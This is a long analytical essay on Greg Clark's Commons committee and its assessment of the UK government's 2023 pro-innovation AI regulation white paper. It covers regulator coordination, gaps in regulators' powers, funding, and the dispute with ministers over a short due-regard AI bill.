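# Greg Clark's committee and its critique of the UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation

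## What did the white paper propose, and how did the committee come to judge it?

On 29 March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a British ministry then seven weeks old, published a white paper on regulating artificial intelligence. A white paper sets out government policy and invites comment, often before a law is drafted. This one proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles to the use of AI across the economy, and ministers did not intend to draft a law, at least at first. The main parliamentary assessment came five months later in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a group of eleven MPs chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark. A final report followed in May 2024, days before Parliament dissolved for a general election. The committee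 accepted existing regulators as a starting point but doubted that they had the coordination, powers and money for the job, and it wanted a law to support the principles sooner than ministers did.

### The plan

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It did not label whole sectors or types of system high-risk. Software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery is fairly harmless even in critical infrastructure, and a chatbot that sorts queries for an online clothes shop does not need the rules that a similar chatbot would need in medical diagnosis. For the same reason, the white paper did not set a rigid legal definition of AI, but described two traits, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity means that a system trained on data may draw inferences its programmers did not foresee,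 and autonomy means that some systems make decisions without a person's continuing control. Each regulator could use these traits to work out a definition for its own field.

Regulators would then apply five principles, which build on a set that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had already adopted:

- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and resist attack throughout its life, and those responsible should keep checking its risks.
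- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, as far as the risk warrants, how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
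- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

None of the five principles had legal force. The government would issue them, and regulators would interpret them at their own discretion, using their existing powers and resources, mostly by publishing guidance for firms. On the fifth, ministers added that their approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

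They also ruled out a new AI regulator, which they thought would cause confusion and probably clash with the existing expert bodies. To keep the system coherent, they proposed six central support functions, which government itself would initially run. It would monitor and evaluate the framework, assess AI risks across the economy, and look out for new developments and gaps. It would support testbeds and "sandboxes", schemes in which regulators help firms bring new products to market. It would also educate businesses and the public, and try to keep the UK's approach compatible with rules abroad. A more detailed list later in the white paper has seven entries because it separates out the job of helping regulators apply the principles consistently, which included identifying gaps in regulators' remits, powers or skills.

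Foundation models fit this design badly. These are general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that other firms adapt to many tasks. The UK government conceded that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It still called specific action premature, and proposed to monitor the models through the central functions, perhaps with a legal requirement to report those above a certain size. It also put off deciding whether the developer of a model, the firm that builds a product on it or the business that uses the product should be liable when something goes wrong.

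### A hiring tool under the plan

Ministers invented a company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, to show how their proposals would work in practice. Its software shortlists candidates from their application forms. Suppose the software learned from the past appointments of an employer that rarely hired women as engineers, and it now rejects a well-qualified woman. This is plausible. As one example of harmful bias, the committee cited evidence from the software company Sage that employment tools associate women's names with traditionally female roles.

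Existing law covers much of this. Discrimination of this kind may breach the Equality Act 2010, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces. Data protection law, enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office, requires the company to process the applicant's personal data fairly and has rules on fully automated decisions. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate also has an interest because the company supplies recruitment services.

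The UK government proposed to add joint guidance, which it would have "supported and encouraged" the three bodies to write. The guidance could cover what information the company should provide about its software, what checks it should make on its suppliers, how it should test for bias and how a rejected candidate might complain. This would help the company, which would no longer have to work out alone how several sets of rules fit together. The applicant would benefit less directly. She might learn that software had turned her down, and she might find a complaints procedure that would not otherwise exist, but her legal claim would not change. Nothing in the plan would oblige the regulators to produce the guidance.

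### Why ministers chose this, and what they admitted

Ministers' main argument was for flexibility. AI was changing quickly, and they feared that rigid legal requirements would hold back innovation and slow the government's response to further changes. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, warned in her foreword against "rushing to legislate too early". Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had reached a similar view in a review of digital regulation. Ministers also trusted the regulators' knowledge of their own fields. They thought a medicines regulator, for example, was better placed to judge diagnostic software than a new general-purpose body. Another concern was the cost to small companies, which have less to spend on their products if they must pay to comply with complicated rules. The vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than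 50 people. Regulators themselves had told the government that an assessment of AI's risks should consider what would be lost by not using it.

These are respectable reasons, and industry largely agreed with them. But the UK government also acknowledged weaknesses in the system it meant to rely on. It called the existing law on AI a "complex patchwork" and reported industry complaints that the lack of cross-cutting rules caused uncertainty. Some risks fell into gaps between regulators. Some regulators had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise, which could make enforcement uneven, and others might stretch their remits to fill the gaps. Government research had found that many regulators, though not all, might be short of technical knowledge, people who understood how one product can fall under several regimes, and information about how AI was changing markets. Ministers asked for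 views on a shared pool of experts as one possible remedy, but did not commit to it.

Some regulators had raised a more difficult concern, that they might have no statutory basis for considering the principles. Guidance and training cannot give them one. Ministers accepted that they might have to intervene further, and raised the idea of a legal duty as a way to do so.

### The timetable and the conditional duty

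The government set a three-stage timetable. In the first six months, to the end of September 2023, it would respond to the consultation, send the principles to regulators with initial guidance, and publish a roadmap for setting up the central functions. It would also study how well key regulators could apply the framework. Between six and twelve months, it would find partner organisations for the first central functions, encourage key regulators to publish their own guidance, and consult on how to measure whether the scheme was working. In the third stage, which began at twelve months and had no end date, it would produce a first version of all the central functions, a draft register of AI risks across the economy, and the first evaluation report, which would cover whether the framework needed a basis in law.

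In paragraph 12 of the executive summary, the UK government carefully qualified its plan for a legal duty. After the initial period, it wrote, "when parliamentary time allows, we anticipate introducing a statutory duty on regulators", one "requiring them to have due regard to the principles". But ministers "will not move to introduce such a statutory duty" if their monitoring "shows that implementation is effective without the need to legislate".

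The duty would be introduced only after a trial period, when Parliament had time, and if monitoring showed that the voluntary version was inadequate. The first evaluation report was due in March 2024 at the earliest, which left little time to act on it before the election that most people expected that year. The duty would also have been light. It would have bound regulators, not companies, and a regulator could have met it by considering a principle and concluding that its sector needed no action.

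### The committee and its inquiry

Select committees are one of Parliament's main ways of holding ministers to account. According to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, each government department has a House of Commons committee of up to eleven members that examines its spending, policies and administration. The members are backbenchers from several parties, and nobody who holds a government post may sit. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes in *Select committees* that a committee can send for witnesses and papers, but it cannot compel a minister to attend and has no accepted means of enforcing a summons on anyone else. Its recommendations are not binding. The government has undertaken to reply to each report within 60 days, but often takes longer.

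Committee reports can still influence policy. A study by University College London's Constitution Unit, funded by the Nuffield Foundation (2011), examined seven departmental committees between 1997 and 2010 and found that governments carried out about a third of the recommendations that called for significant policy change. The researchers suspected that committees had more influence by making officials and ministers take more care when they imagined having to defend a decision in front of one.

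The committee's criticism is hard to dismiss as opposition politics, because Clark was a Conservative examining a Conservative government and his party held six of the eleven seats, including his own. Labour had four and the Scottish National Party one. Clark had been business secretary from 2016 to 2019 and had chaired the committee since January 2020, apart from a break in 2022 when he briefly rejoined the cabinet. Five Conservatives and three Labour members attended the meeting on 19 July 2023 that approved the interim report, and the minutes record no vote against any part of it.

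The committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, as UKAuthority reported, and said that it would examine the forthcoming white paper. By the time of its interim report, the committee had published over 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses, including AI researchers, company executives, a trade union leader and a police intelligence director.

On the details of the white paper, the interim report relies more on the committee's own reading than its long list of witnesses might suggest. The UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* page gives 25 November 2022 as the deadline for submissions, so anyone who met it could comment only on the outline that ministers had published the previous July. Eight of the 24 witnesses appeared after the day of the white paper's publication. Jen Gennai of Google and Hugh Milward of Microsoft, whom the committee quoted as supportive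 voices from industry, spoke five weeks before publication. No regulator gave oral evidence to the inquiry until October 2023, and no minister did until December.

### Twelve challenges and a verdict

The committee judged the white paper against its own list of twelve challenges that any scheme for governing AI must meet, and told ministers to explain how they would address each one. Five are mostly about harm to people and who is responsible for it: bias, privacy, misrepresentation (faked images or speech), the "black box" problem of systems whose results cannot be explained, and liability when a third party uses a model to do harm. Four concern who can build AI and what they can build it from: access to data, access to computing power, the choice between open and proprietary code, and intellectual property and copyright. The last three are employment, international coordination and the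 "existential challenge", the possibility that AI threatens human life. Clark told The Independent that none took priority and that they "all have to be addressed together".

The white paper could not have met all of the committee's challenges, because the UK government had expressly left access to data, computing capacity and the balance between content producers and AI developers outside its proposals, though it pointed to separate work on copyright and computing. Bias, opacity and liability did fall squarely within the five principles. For these, the question was whether principles without legal force, applied by regulators of very uneven strength, would be enough.

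The committee welcomed the white paper as "an initial effort to engage with a complex task". It also judged that the approach was "already risking falling behind the pace of development of AI".

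## Could existing regulators do the job?

The committee called a sectoral approach "a sensible starting point" because new bodies take time to set up, and it did not ask for a new AI regulator. But it doubted that existing regulators would work together well enough or had the legal powers, money and staff they needed. Its final report, which UK Parliament published on 28 May 2024, has a chapter on these doubts. The Labour government that took office that July replied on 10 January 2025, according to UK Parliament. It kept the sectoral approach. In February 2026, however, its AI minister had still not seen an overall analysis of gaps in AI regulation, which the committee had first requested in August 2023.

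### Coordination

Many uses of AI fall under more than one regulator. Recruitment software, an example ministers gave, falls under three. Only one of them, the Information Commissioner's Office, belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which several witnesses praised as a model of cooperation. The forum's other members are Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

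Industry witnesses wanted to build on the forum. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade body for technology companies, suggested "formalised structures to co-ordinate approaches between regulators", in effect a larger DRCF. RELX, an information and analytics company, thought every regulator likely to issue guidance or rules on AI should deal with the others through the forum. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, saw "a lot of advantages" in regulating AI by context but expected the difficulty to be putting the principles into practice.

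The committee concluded from this evidence that meeting all twelve of its challenges "may require a more well-developed central coordinating function" than ministers had offered, but it did not describe one. When it recounted this conclusion in its final report nine months later, it overstated it, writing that the government "would likely need" such a function.

Clark returned to the subject when Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, gave evidence in December 2023. He pointed out that the DRCF was "a self-selecting group" and that AI affected many more regulators than its members, and asked who decided which regulators could join. The UK Parliament transcript shows that Donelan accepted the description and said ministers would consider other forums if they found gaps. When Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked whether the DRCF should expand and have more resources, Donelan answered that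 the government had just given it £2 million. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, added that regulators with an interest in employment or education were already meeting to discuss AI, and that not every conversation needed "a defined forum".

Munby had a point, because four national health bodies, including the medicines regulator, had worked outside the DRCF to launch a joint service that tells developers and health providers what rules and guidance to follow. But informal contact does not settle which regulator should act when each thinks a case belongs to another. It also favours regulators that can spare people for the meetings.

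In February 2024, in its response to the white paper consultation, the government proposed a more formal arrangement: a steering committee of government representatives and key regulators to "support knowledge exchange and coordination on AI governance". Clark's committee wanted this body to have more authority, and recommended in its final report that it give guidance and, "where necessary, direction" to regulators with overlapping remits, while respecting their independence. Clark's committee also asked for proposals on joint investigations, simpler referral of cases between regulators, and better sharing of information. Simpler referral would let the rejected applicant complain to any of the three regulators without first working out which was the right one.

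Directing regulators is harder to reconcile with their independence than the wording of Clark's committee suggests. Regulators get their duties from statute, so giving a committee of officials the power to direct them would probably have required new legislation. Clark's committee did not discuss that problem.

Labour ministers focused instead on guidance, promising to help regulators continue developing it for their own sectors, partly through the new Regulatory Innovation Office, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In December 2025 an MP asked what DSIT was doing to support a coordinated framework across regulators. In a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan named the DRCF, the Regulatory Innovation Office and a proposed AI Growth Lab, in which several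 regulators would together supervise trials of AI products.

Narayan did not mention the steering committee. It may still have met, but a working committee would have been an obvious thing to mention in answer to the question. The Growth Lab would help companies test and launch products, but would do little for someone whose complaint falls between two regulators.

On 4 February 2026 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers. According to Computer Weekly, they warned that a disconnected approach risked falling behind AI without stronger coordination and more resources. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 regulators with remits relating to AI. In September the joint committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) listed fragmented regulation among the problems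 with existing protections, and the committee's chair called for a single AI regulator.

### Powers

Better coordination doesn't help if none of the regulators has the power to act. In October 2023, Clark asked Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, whether Ofcom would regulate deepfakes, which pass off invented words or images as those of a real person (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence*, 2023, transcript of evidence). Dawes said that Ofcom was working with the broadcasters it licenses, and that the Online Safety Bill, which she expected to become law the next day, would give it a specific duty concerning foreign interference in elections. Ofcom had no wider remit over disinformation. Government and Parliament had decided, after debate, not to treat disinformation as an explicit harm, particularly for adults.

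Clark thought Ofcom should therefore be telling ministers which powers it lacked. Dawes agreed that government should have a function to look for gaps. She did not agree that giving the five principles legal force would close this gap, because Parliament would still have to pass a specific law giving a regulator the new responsibility. She was right, and this strengthens the case for a systematic search, because general principles cannot give a regulator a remit it lacks.

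In its interim report, the committee had asked the government for a gap analysis covering regulators' resources and capacity, and whether any needed new powers to apply and enforce the principles. This was a modest request, since ministers had already promised much of it in the white paper.

On 13 December 2023 Stringer asked Donelan whether the analysis had begun. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she replied that it was "very much at the heart" of the work that DSIT's central risk function did with regulators. Clark asked whether the government would publish it, and Donelan said, "We have not done it as formally as you are identifying". She argued that AI was changing so quickly that a single analysis might look totally different a few months later, and that the department needed to do the work constantly.

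Munby called the process systematic because officials were asking all the regulators about their capabilities and powers. She said it was also continuous and had not produced a clear list of gaps. Clark compared the task to preparing for a pandemic, when nobody knows exactly where the threat will come from, and suggested that the government share its analysis and keep it up to date. Munby said only that "there may come a point" when it would be appropriate to share more.

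The pace of change was a weak reason for not publishing, because ministers planned to publish a register of AI risks that would go out of date just as fast. Munby argued more convincingly that regulators already had the basic legal powers, because British regulation typically sets outcomes, and that they mainly needed guidance on how to use them. Data protection law already requires fairness, for example, and the Information Commissioner can explain what fairness means for an AI system without any new power. In some conversations, regulators had decided as they learned more that they did not need the powers they had first considered.

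Relying on existing regulators suits the recruitment example, where the Equality Act and data protection law already apply, but not deepfakes. Asking each regulator about its own remit is also a poor way to discover harms that fall outside every regulator's remit. The government issued its first guidance on the principles on 6 February 2024, more than four months after its own deadline.

On the same day, the government promised in its consultation response to review "potential gaps in existing regulatory powers and remits" with regulators and other departments. Clark welcomed this in a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee press notice, *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*. The commitment, as the committee later quoted it, had no deadline and did not include publishing the results.

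In its final report in May, shortly before the election, the committee again welcomed the analysis but warned that Parliament no longer had time to change any regulator's powers, whatever the analysis found. It thought this could "undermine the UK's overall approach". It said the next government should complete the work, publish the results and introduce any necessary legislation so that it could become law as soon as possible after the election.

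Whittaker summarised the new government's reply in *Governance of AI*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon. Ministers believed that in most cases "our existing expert regulators are best placed to apply rules" to AI, and promised to support those regulators. The summary of their reply on regulators includes no date for the gap analysis and no commitment to publish it.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the successor to Clark's committee, asked Narayan on 25 February 2026 whether anyone had completed the gap analysis and what it had found. Their exchange appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an uncorrected transcript. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps on AI were. DSIT had instead searched for gaps one harm at a time. Onwurah asked whether every regulator had reviewed its own field.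 Narayan could not say for those outside the department's remit, and accepted that any confidence he had about gaps did not extend to other sectors. Munby had told MPs more than two years earlier that officials were going through all the regulators.

Narayan did report one gap. The Online Safety Act covered services on which users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites, so a chatbot that offered neither contact between users nor live search could fall outside it. The government had asked Parliament for powers to close the gap. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 now allowed the government to apply the rules on illegal content to unregulated chatbots.

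Both sides can claim support from this case. Ministers found a gap without a formal analysis and took powers to close it, much as Donelan had said they would. But closing it took a change in the law, which Munby had thought regulators would not usually need, and the change came more than two years after the committee asked for a systematic search. Searching harm by harm also tends to find gaps only after people have been hurt or have complained. A formal analysis in 2024 might have found this one earlier, since finding it required little more than comparing the Act's categories with the chatbots already on the market.

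### Money

In the final report the committee summed up the challenge for regulators in one word, "capacity". The government's February 2024 response had included £10 million to "jumpstart regulators' AI capabilities" through research and practical tools. Ministers had also asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The committee imagined an equal division of the money among them:

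£10,000,000 ÷ 14 ≈ £714,000 each

The committee then put one share at approximately 0.0085% of Microsoft's UK turnover for the year to June 2023. That implies a turnover of about £8.4 billion, which is consistent with the newspaper report the committee cited. The committee concluded that the £10 million was "clearly insufficient", particularly when compared with the UK revenues of leading AI developers.

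The calculation is correct and gives a fair idea of how small the fund was beside one of the companies whose products regulators would have to understand, but it doesn't show how much money regulators need. Turnover is a company's total sales, including sales that have nothing to do with AI, while a regulator's costs depend on how many firms it supervises and how many difficult investigations it takes on. If Microsoft had sold half as much in Britain, the percentage would have doubled without making the regulators any better off. The government also had not said that it would share the £10 million equally, and the money came on top of existing budgets.

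A share of £714,000 would pay for seven AI specialists for one year, if each cost a regulator £100,000 a year (a round number for illustration). That would make more difference to a small regulator with no such staff than to Ofcom, which already had about 50 people working on data science and machine learning. Both would have to find the money again the following year.

The committee could have made a more telling comparison with the government's other spending on AI. Its final report includes a National Audit Office estimate that the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team that builds AI tools for government departments, would need £101 million over five years. That is about £20 million a year, twice what ministers had offered to all the regulators together. This comparison better indicates how much priority ministers gave the regulators, though it also doesn't establish how much money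 the regulators needed.

Ofcom was the committee's main example of a regulator under strain. The committee quoted Dawes as saying that Ofcom had worked for many years under "a flat cash budget cap from the Treasury" and would need new resources if ministers asked it to do more on AI. It left out her next sentence, in which she said that for Ofcom's existing remit "our current resourcing is broadly adequate right now". In the full Science, Innovation and Technology Committee transcript, Clark thought 50 specialists was a small number for an organisation of about 1,350 people, while Dawes thought it was "enough for now". Her warning was about future work, but it still matters because the government's plan consisted largely of asking regulators to do more about AI without a new budget for it.

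Evidence from other bodies supports the committee better than Ofcom's evidence does. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, which the final report cites, found in February 2024 that some regulators seemed to lack the resources to perform even their existing functions well. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an advisory body, had heard from some regulators that tight finances limited how quickly and how widely they could respond to AI.

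Clark's committee wanted the next government to announce more money for regulators, in an amount agreed with them, and to consider a one-off or regular levy on industry. Regulators commonly charge the industries they oversee. The FCA gets all its funding from fees on the firms it regulates, and Ofcom charges broadcasters, telecoms companies and postal firms. The Information Commissioner's Office gets its money from fees and a government grant.

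A levy on AI companies would help Ofcom less than Dawes's evidence might suggest. Ofcom already has companies it can charge, but its spending is capped, and the Treasury would have to raise the cap before Ofcom could use any new income. A levy would most help regulators that have no industry to charge. The committee did not say which AI companies should pay, how much, or who would divide the money.

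In their January 2025 response, quoted by Whittaker, Labour ministers said they were committed to "ensuring that regulators have the right expertise and resources". They promised funding to improve regulators' AI capabilities, but Whittaker's summary mentions neither an amount nor a levy. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from that July, Lord Vallance (2025), by then a minister, repeated the commitment to build capability. He had favoured a similarly flexible approach as the previous government's chief scientific adviser, and he still thought existing regulators should oversee "the vast majority of AI systems".

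Outsiders were less satisfied. In October 2025, according to UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the government had announced no plans to address "the significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing". In February 2026, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers had recently announced an AI capability fund for regulators, again without giving an amount. Narayan also said Ofcom had greatly increased its hiring of machine learning engineers, but worried that people misusing AI might automate faster than the regulators trying to stop them.

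Regulators differed a good deal in how well they could cope. FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reported in April that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England had told the House of Commons Treasury Committee they were not taking a risky "wait and see" approach to AI. They said that existing rules already applied to AI in finance and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. The FCA can recover its costs from banks and insurers, but the EHRC has no such industry to charge. Computer Weekly reported that the EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, had told MPs and peers in February that resources were the greatest hurdle.

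## Why did the committee want a law, and so quickly?

The committee wanted a law because it expected other countries' rules to overtake a British plan with no legal force, and it wanted one quickly because Parliament was running out of time before an election. It asked for a short bill in the session that opened in November 2023, but ministers left one out of that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned bills. They said they would have to legislate eventually but needed to understand the technology first. Clark's argument that a short bill would do no harm was mostly convincing, but his case that it would do much good was weaker.

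### The argument for a bill

In its interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that ministers should bring forward "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" once the new session of Parliament opened. It argued that AI was already developing faster than the plan for governing it. The new session would be the last before the general election, and the committee thought a new government was unlikely to get a law through until late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. It also pointed out that ministers had said they might legislate, at a minimum to make regulators have due regard to the five principles. The European Union was negotiating the final text of its AI Act, which the committee argued could become "the de facto standard and be hard to displace".

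The committee was less precise about what it wanted. Beyond the due-regard duty, the bill might include "any further requirements that may emerge", which the committee did not describe. It directly asked ministers to confirm whether they would introduce AI legislation "in the next Parliament". It presumably meant the next session, since the next Parliament would not begin until after the election, and the committee was warning against that delay.

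The committee was right about the calendar. A bill that has not passed when Parliament dissolves is lost, and a new government needs time to prepare its own. But ministers had planned to try the voluntary version first. If they waited for their first evaluation, they would probably have no time left to act on it, but legislating in November would mean imposing a duty before they knew whether anyone needed it.

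Parliament could have passed the duty and let ministers hold it back until their monitoring showed a need, since British Acts often leave ministers to decide when a provision comes into force. The committee did not suggest this in its interim report. It also called the duty a "commitment", although ministers had said they would drop it if the voluntary scheme worked.

The EU step is the weakest of the four. The draft AI Act sorted systems by risk, banned some uses and placed obligations on companies. A firm that wants to sell in the EU's large market has to comply, and may find it cheaper to build one product to the EU's rules than to make another for Britain. A duty on British regulators to consider five principles would hardly change that, and would give other governments little to copy. The duty might have made the British approach look more settled, but it could not have competed with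 the AI Act as a standard for companies.

Clark also pointed to the United States, where the White House had issued an executive order on AI at the end of October. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 8 November, he read out parts of a draft White House memorandum that would make each government agency appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. The US government was moving faster than Britain's on existing risks, but the president had acted without a new law from Congress, so the example supports quicker action more clearly than it supports a bill.

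### Was the plan too slow?

The simplest test of the committee's first step is whether ministers kept to their own timetable. They had promised to give regulators initial guidance on the principles and respond to the white paper consultation by the end of September 2023, but they did neither in time. On 8 November Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies, told the committee that ministers hoped to publish the response that year. Eight days later the government gave the same timing in its reply to the interim report, according to the law firm Bristows' *AI Governance Update*. By 13 December the date had moved to the new year. Donelan explained that November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park had given ministers a good deal to think about.

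The government published the guidance with its response, which Donelan (2024) announced in a written statement on 6 February. It had promoted its plan mainly as agile, but the first step took more than ten months instead of six.

The committee was right that the plan was slow, but a law would not necessarily have been faster. Donelan told the committee that legislation takes about a year on average, while the next generation of AI models was due within six months. On that estimate, even a bill introduced in November 2023 might not have become law before an election, though a very short one could have moved faster. A bill also would not have produced the late guidance, which DSIT officials had to write in either case.

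The committee and ministers agreed that AI was moving fast. The committee concluded that Britain had to legislate soon, while ministers thought that anything they enacted might be out of date. The ministers' argument is strong against detailed rules for particular kinds of model but weak against a duty to consider fairness or safety. Those general principles do not depend on how the technology develops, which is why ministers had chosen them.

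### What a due-regard duty does

British law already uses duties of this kind. The Equality Act 2010, for example, requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. A body under such a duty must genuinely consider the matter when it takes a decision, and be able to show that it did, but it does not have to reach any particular result. A court may overturn a decision if the body ignored the matter, but will not normally do so just because the judge would have given the matter more weight.

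The UK government described its proposed duty the same way in the white paper. In the example of the recruitment software that rejects a well-qualified woman, the Equality and Human Rights Commission would have to consider whether applicants could contest such decisions. It might then publish guidance on complaints, or conclude that equality law already dealt with the problem and record its reasons. The applicant could not sue the company for breaching a principle.

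The due-regard duty would have most helped regulators who had told ministers that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles, because it would have made doing so lawful. A regulator can act only within the limits that Parliament has set for it. If it demands explainable software without a basis in its statute, a company may challenge it in court. At the November hearing, Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member of the committee, said that regulators should not find themselves acting "ultra vires", or beyond their legal powers.

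It would not have let regulators do anything else they could not already do. A regulator without the power to inspect a company's software would still lack it, and a harm outside every regulator's remit would remain outside. Clark blurred this distinction the day after the King's Speech, when he said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press notice *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) that the committee had called for the bill "to make sure existing regulators' powers are up to date". Updating those powers would have required separate clauses for each regulator whose powers fell short, and nobody could draft them without the gap analysis that ministers had not done.

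A bill limited to the duty would therefore have addressed few of the committee's other doubts. It might have helped coordination a little, since every regulator would have worked from the same list of principles, but it would not have settled which of them should take a case. It would have given regulators some extra work and no money. Of the committee's twelve challenges, it would have touched on those that overlap with the principles, such as bias and systems whose results nobody can explain, but not access to computing power, copyright or jobs.

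On 8 November, Clark asked Mian which regulator was responsible for stopping deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian named the Electoral Commission but could not say whether it had the powers it needed, and a duty to consider the white paper's five principles would not have changed those powers.

The UK government received 409 written responses to its consultation, and reported that most of those who addressed the question agreed the duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry it out. About a third wanted further legal measures, often wider powers to investigate. A couple thought any duty should fall on companies rather than regulators. Others wanted ministers to first see how the voluntary version interacted with existing law, as the government planned to do.

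### The case for waiting

Sunak had signalled in July 2023 that a bill was unlikely. He told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that "we can probably do lots of this without legislation". The government could first work out what safeguards it wanted, get access to the companies' models and test them. That was a reasonable way to begin with the most advanced models, because governments knew very little about them, and companies did agree at the Bletchley summit to let governments test new ones before release. But Sunak was talking about the safety of models, and nobody needed access to a model to decide whether a regulator of employment agencies should have to consider fairness.

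Industry witnesses gave ministers more support. Jen Gennai of Google favoured principles that would allow innovation within "guardrails". Hugh Milward of Microsoft called the EU's approach "a model of how not to do it", and Katherine Holden of techUK objected to its fixed list of high-risk uses, which she thought would date quickly. In June 2023 executives from 150 businesses signed an open letter warning that the European Parliament's version of the AI Act would heavily regulate foundation models regardless of their use.

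These witnesses had an obvious interest in lighter rules, though Holden's objection is a good one regardless. But they were criticising a law that put obligations on companies, whereas a due-regard duty puts none on them directly and fits easily with a preference for principles. Their evidence is an argument against copying the EU, which the committee had not proposed.

Mian offered a better defence at the November hearing, saying DSIT had "not yet seen evidence" that regulators lacked the powers to deal with AI's risks. The Information Commissioner was already taking enforcement action under existing law, and the competition regulator was studying foundation models. Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. Mian called the decision whether to legislate further "finely balanced".

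Clark replied that if two regulators needed new powers, it would be extraordinary if none of the others did. Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparations for the summit, thought the others might not need them. Outside general-purpose models, he argued, AI mostly makes familiar harms more common. Someone could already fake a photograph of an MP with ordinary software, and a medicine must be safe whether a person or a machine designed it. Regulators would need more people and skills, but not necessarily new powers. Clark accepted that this was possible, but thought it "worth checking that rather than assuming it".

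Clark's answer was right. Clifford's argument is plausible for medicines, where a regulator already checks every product before sale, but neither he nor Mian could say whether it held for elections. Clark's answer, however, supports the committee's request for a gap analysis more than its request for a bill. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member of the committee, had his own doubts. He said there was perhaps less agreement on the need for legislation than when the inquiry began, and recalled an academic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology telling the committee that almost all the necessary regulation already existed.

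The government's formal reply came on 16 November, nine days after the King's Speech had settled the matter. According to the *Governance of AI Report* summary by Wiggin, another law firm, ministers accepted the twelve challenges but did not want to hurry into legislation. They wanted to learn more about what AI could do, what risks it posed and what rules might work, and expected the summit and the new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to supply the evidence. Bristows thought much of the reply repeated earlier announcements.

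### The one-clause bill

Clark called the missing bill "disappointing" and warned that by 2025 it might be too late for the British approach to become the international standard. Two days after the King's Speech, he asked Donelan in the Commons to reconsider (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). She answered that the government would "eventually have to legislate" but had to get the timing right.

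Clark had more time to press Donelan on 13 December, when she appeared before the committee. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for that day, she confirmed that there would be no AI bill in that parliamentary session and said that the government did not want to stifle innovation. Clark asked how "a one-clause Bill" telling regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles would stifle innovation.

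Donelan did not say what the problem would be. She replied that regulators had to obey the law anyway, and that the white paper was meant to make their work more consistent. When Clark asked again, she said the duty was only one of the things people might want in a law. He reminded her that it was the one the government had proposed. She accepted that "eventually we will have to get to that point", but thought it would be "very peculiar" to pass a bill on that alone.

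Clark had much the stronger argument. A light duty on regulators might conceivably have slowed innovation if cautious regulators had responded with a lot of new guidance, but Donelan did not argue this, and it would have been an odd argument from a minister who was asking them to write guidance. Even if the bill would have been peculiar, it need not have done any damage. Her wish to understand the risks first was a good reason to delay rules for advanced models, but not to delay the duty, because ministers had already decided that they wanted regulators to apply the five principles.

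Donelan had a stronger argument about how much a single clause could achieve. If ministers expected to need a broader law, they could reasonably prefer to legislate once. The committee's own complaints about powers and money also suggested that a larger bill was needed. Clark therefore asked whether she now envisaged a broader bill than the white paper had suggested. Donelan said that ministers had decided neither its contents nor its timing, so she had rejected the small bill in favour of a larger one without any plan for it.

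Neither Clark nor Donelan was quite accurate about what the white paper had promised. Clark said the government had stated that the duty "would be needed", but ministers had written only that they anticipated it, and had kept the option of dropping it. That reservation was Donelan's best defence. Instead, she correctly pointed out that the white paper had not promised a law within that Parliament, then conceded that legislation would have to come.

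Metcalfe asked at the same hearing whether the EU's new law gave it an advantage. According to Decision Marketing's *‘Never say never’ but Govt resists fresh calls for AI law*, Donelan replied that legislation took too long for a technology that developed so quickly. She had also told Clark that the EU's new AI Office would not be fully working for two to three years, whereas Britain's institute could already evaluate models. This gave Britain a lead in testing the most advanced systems, but it would be little help to someone rejected by ordinary recruitment software.

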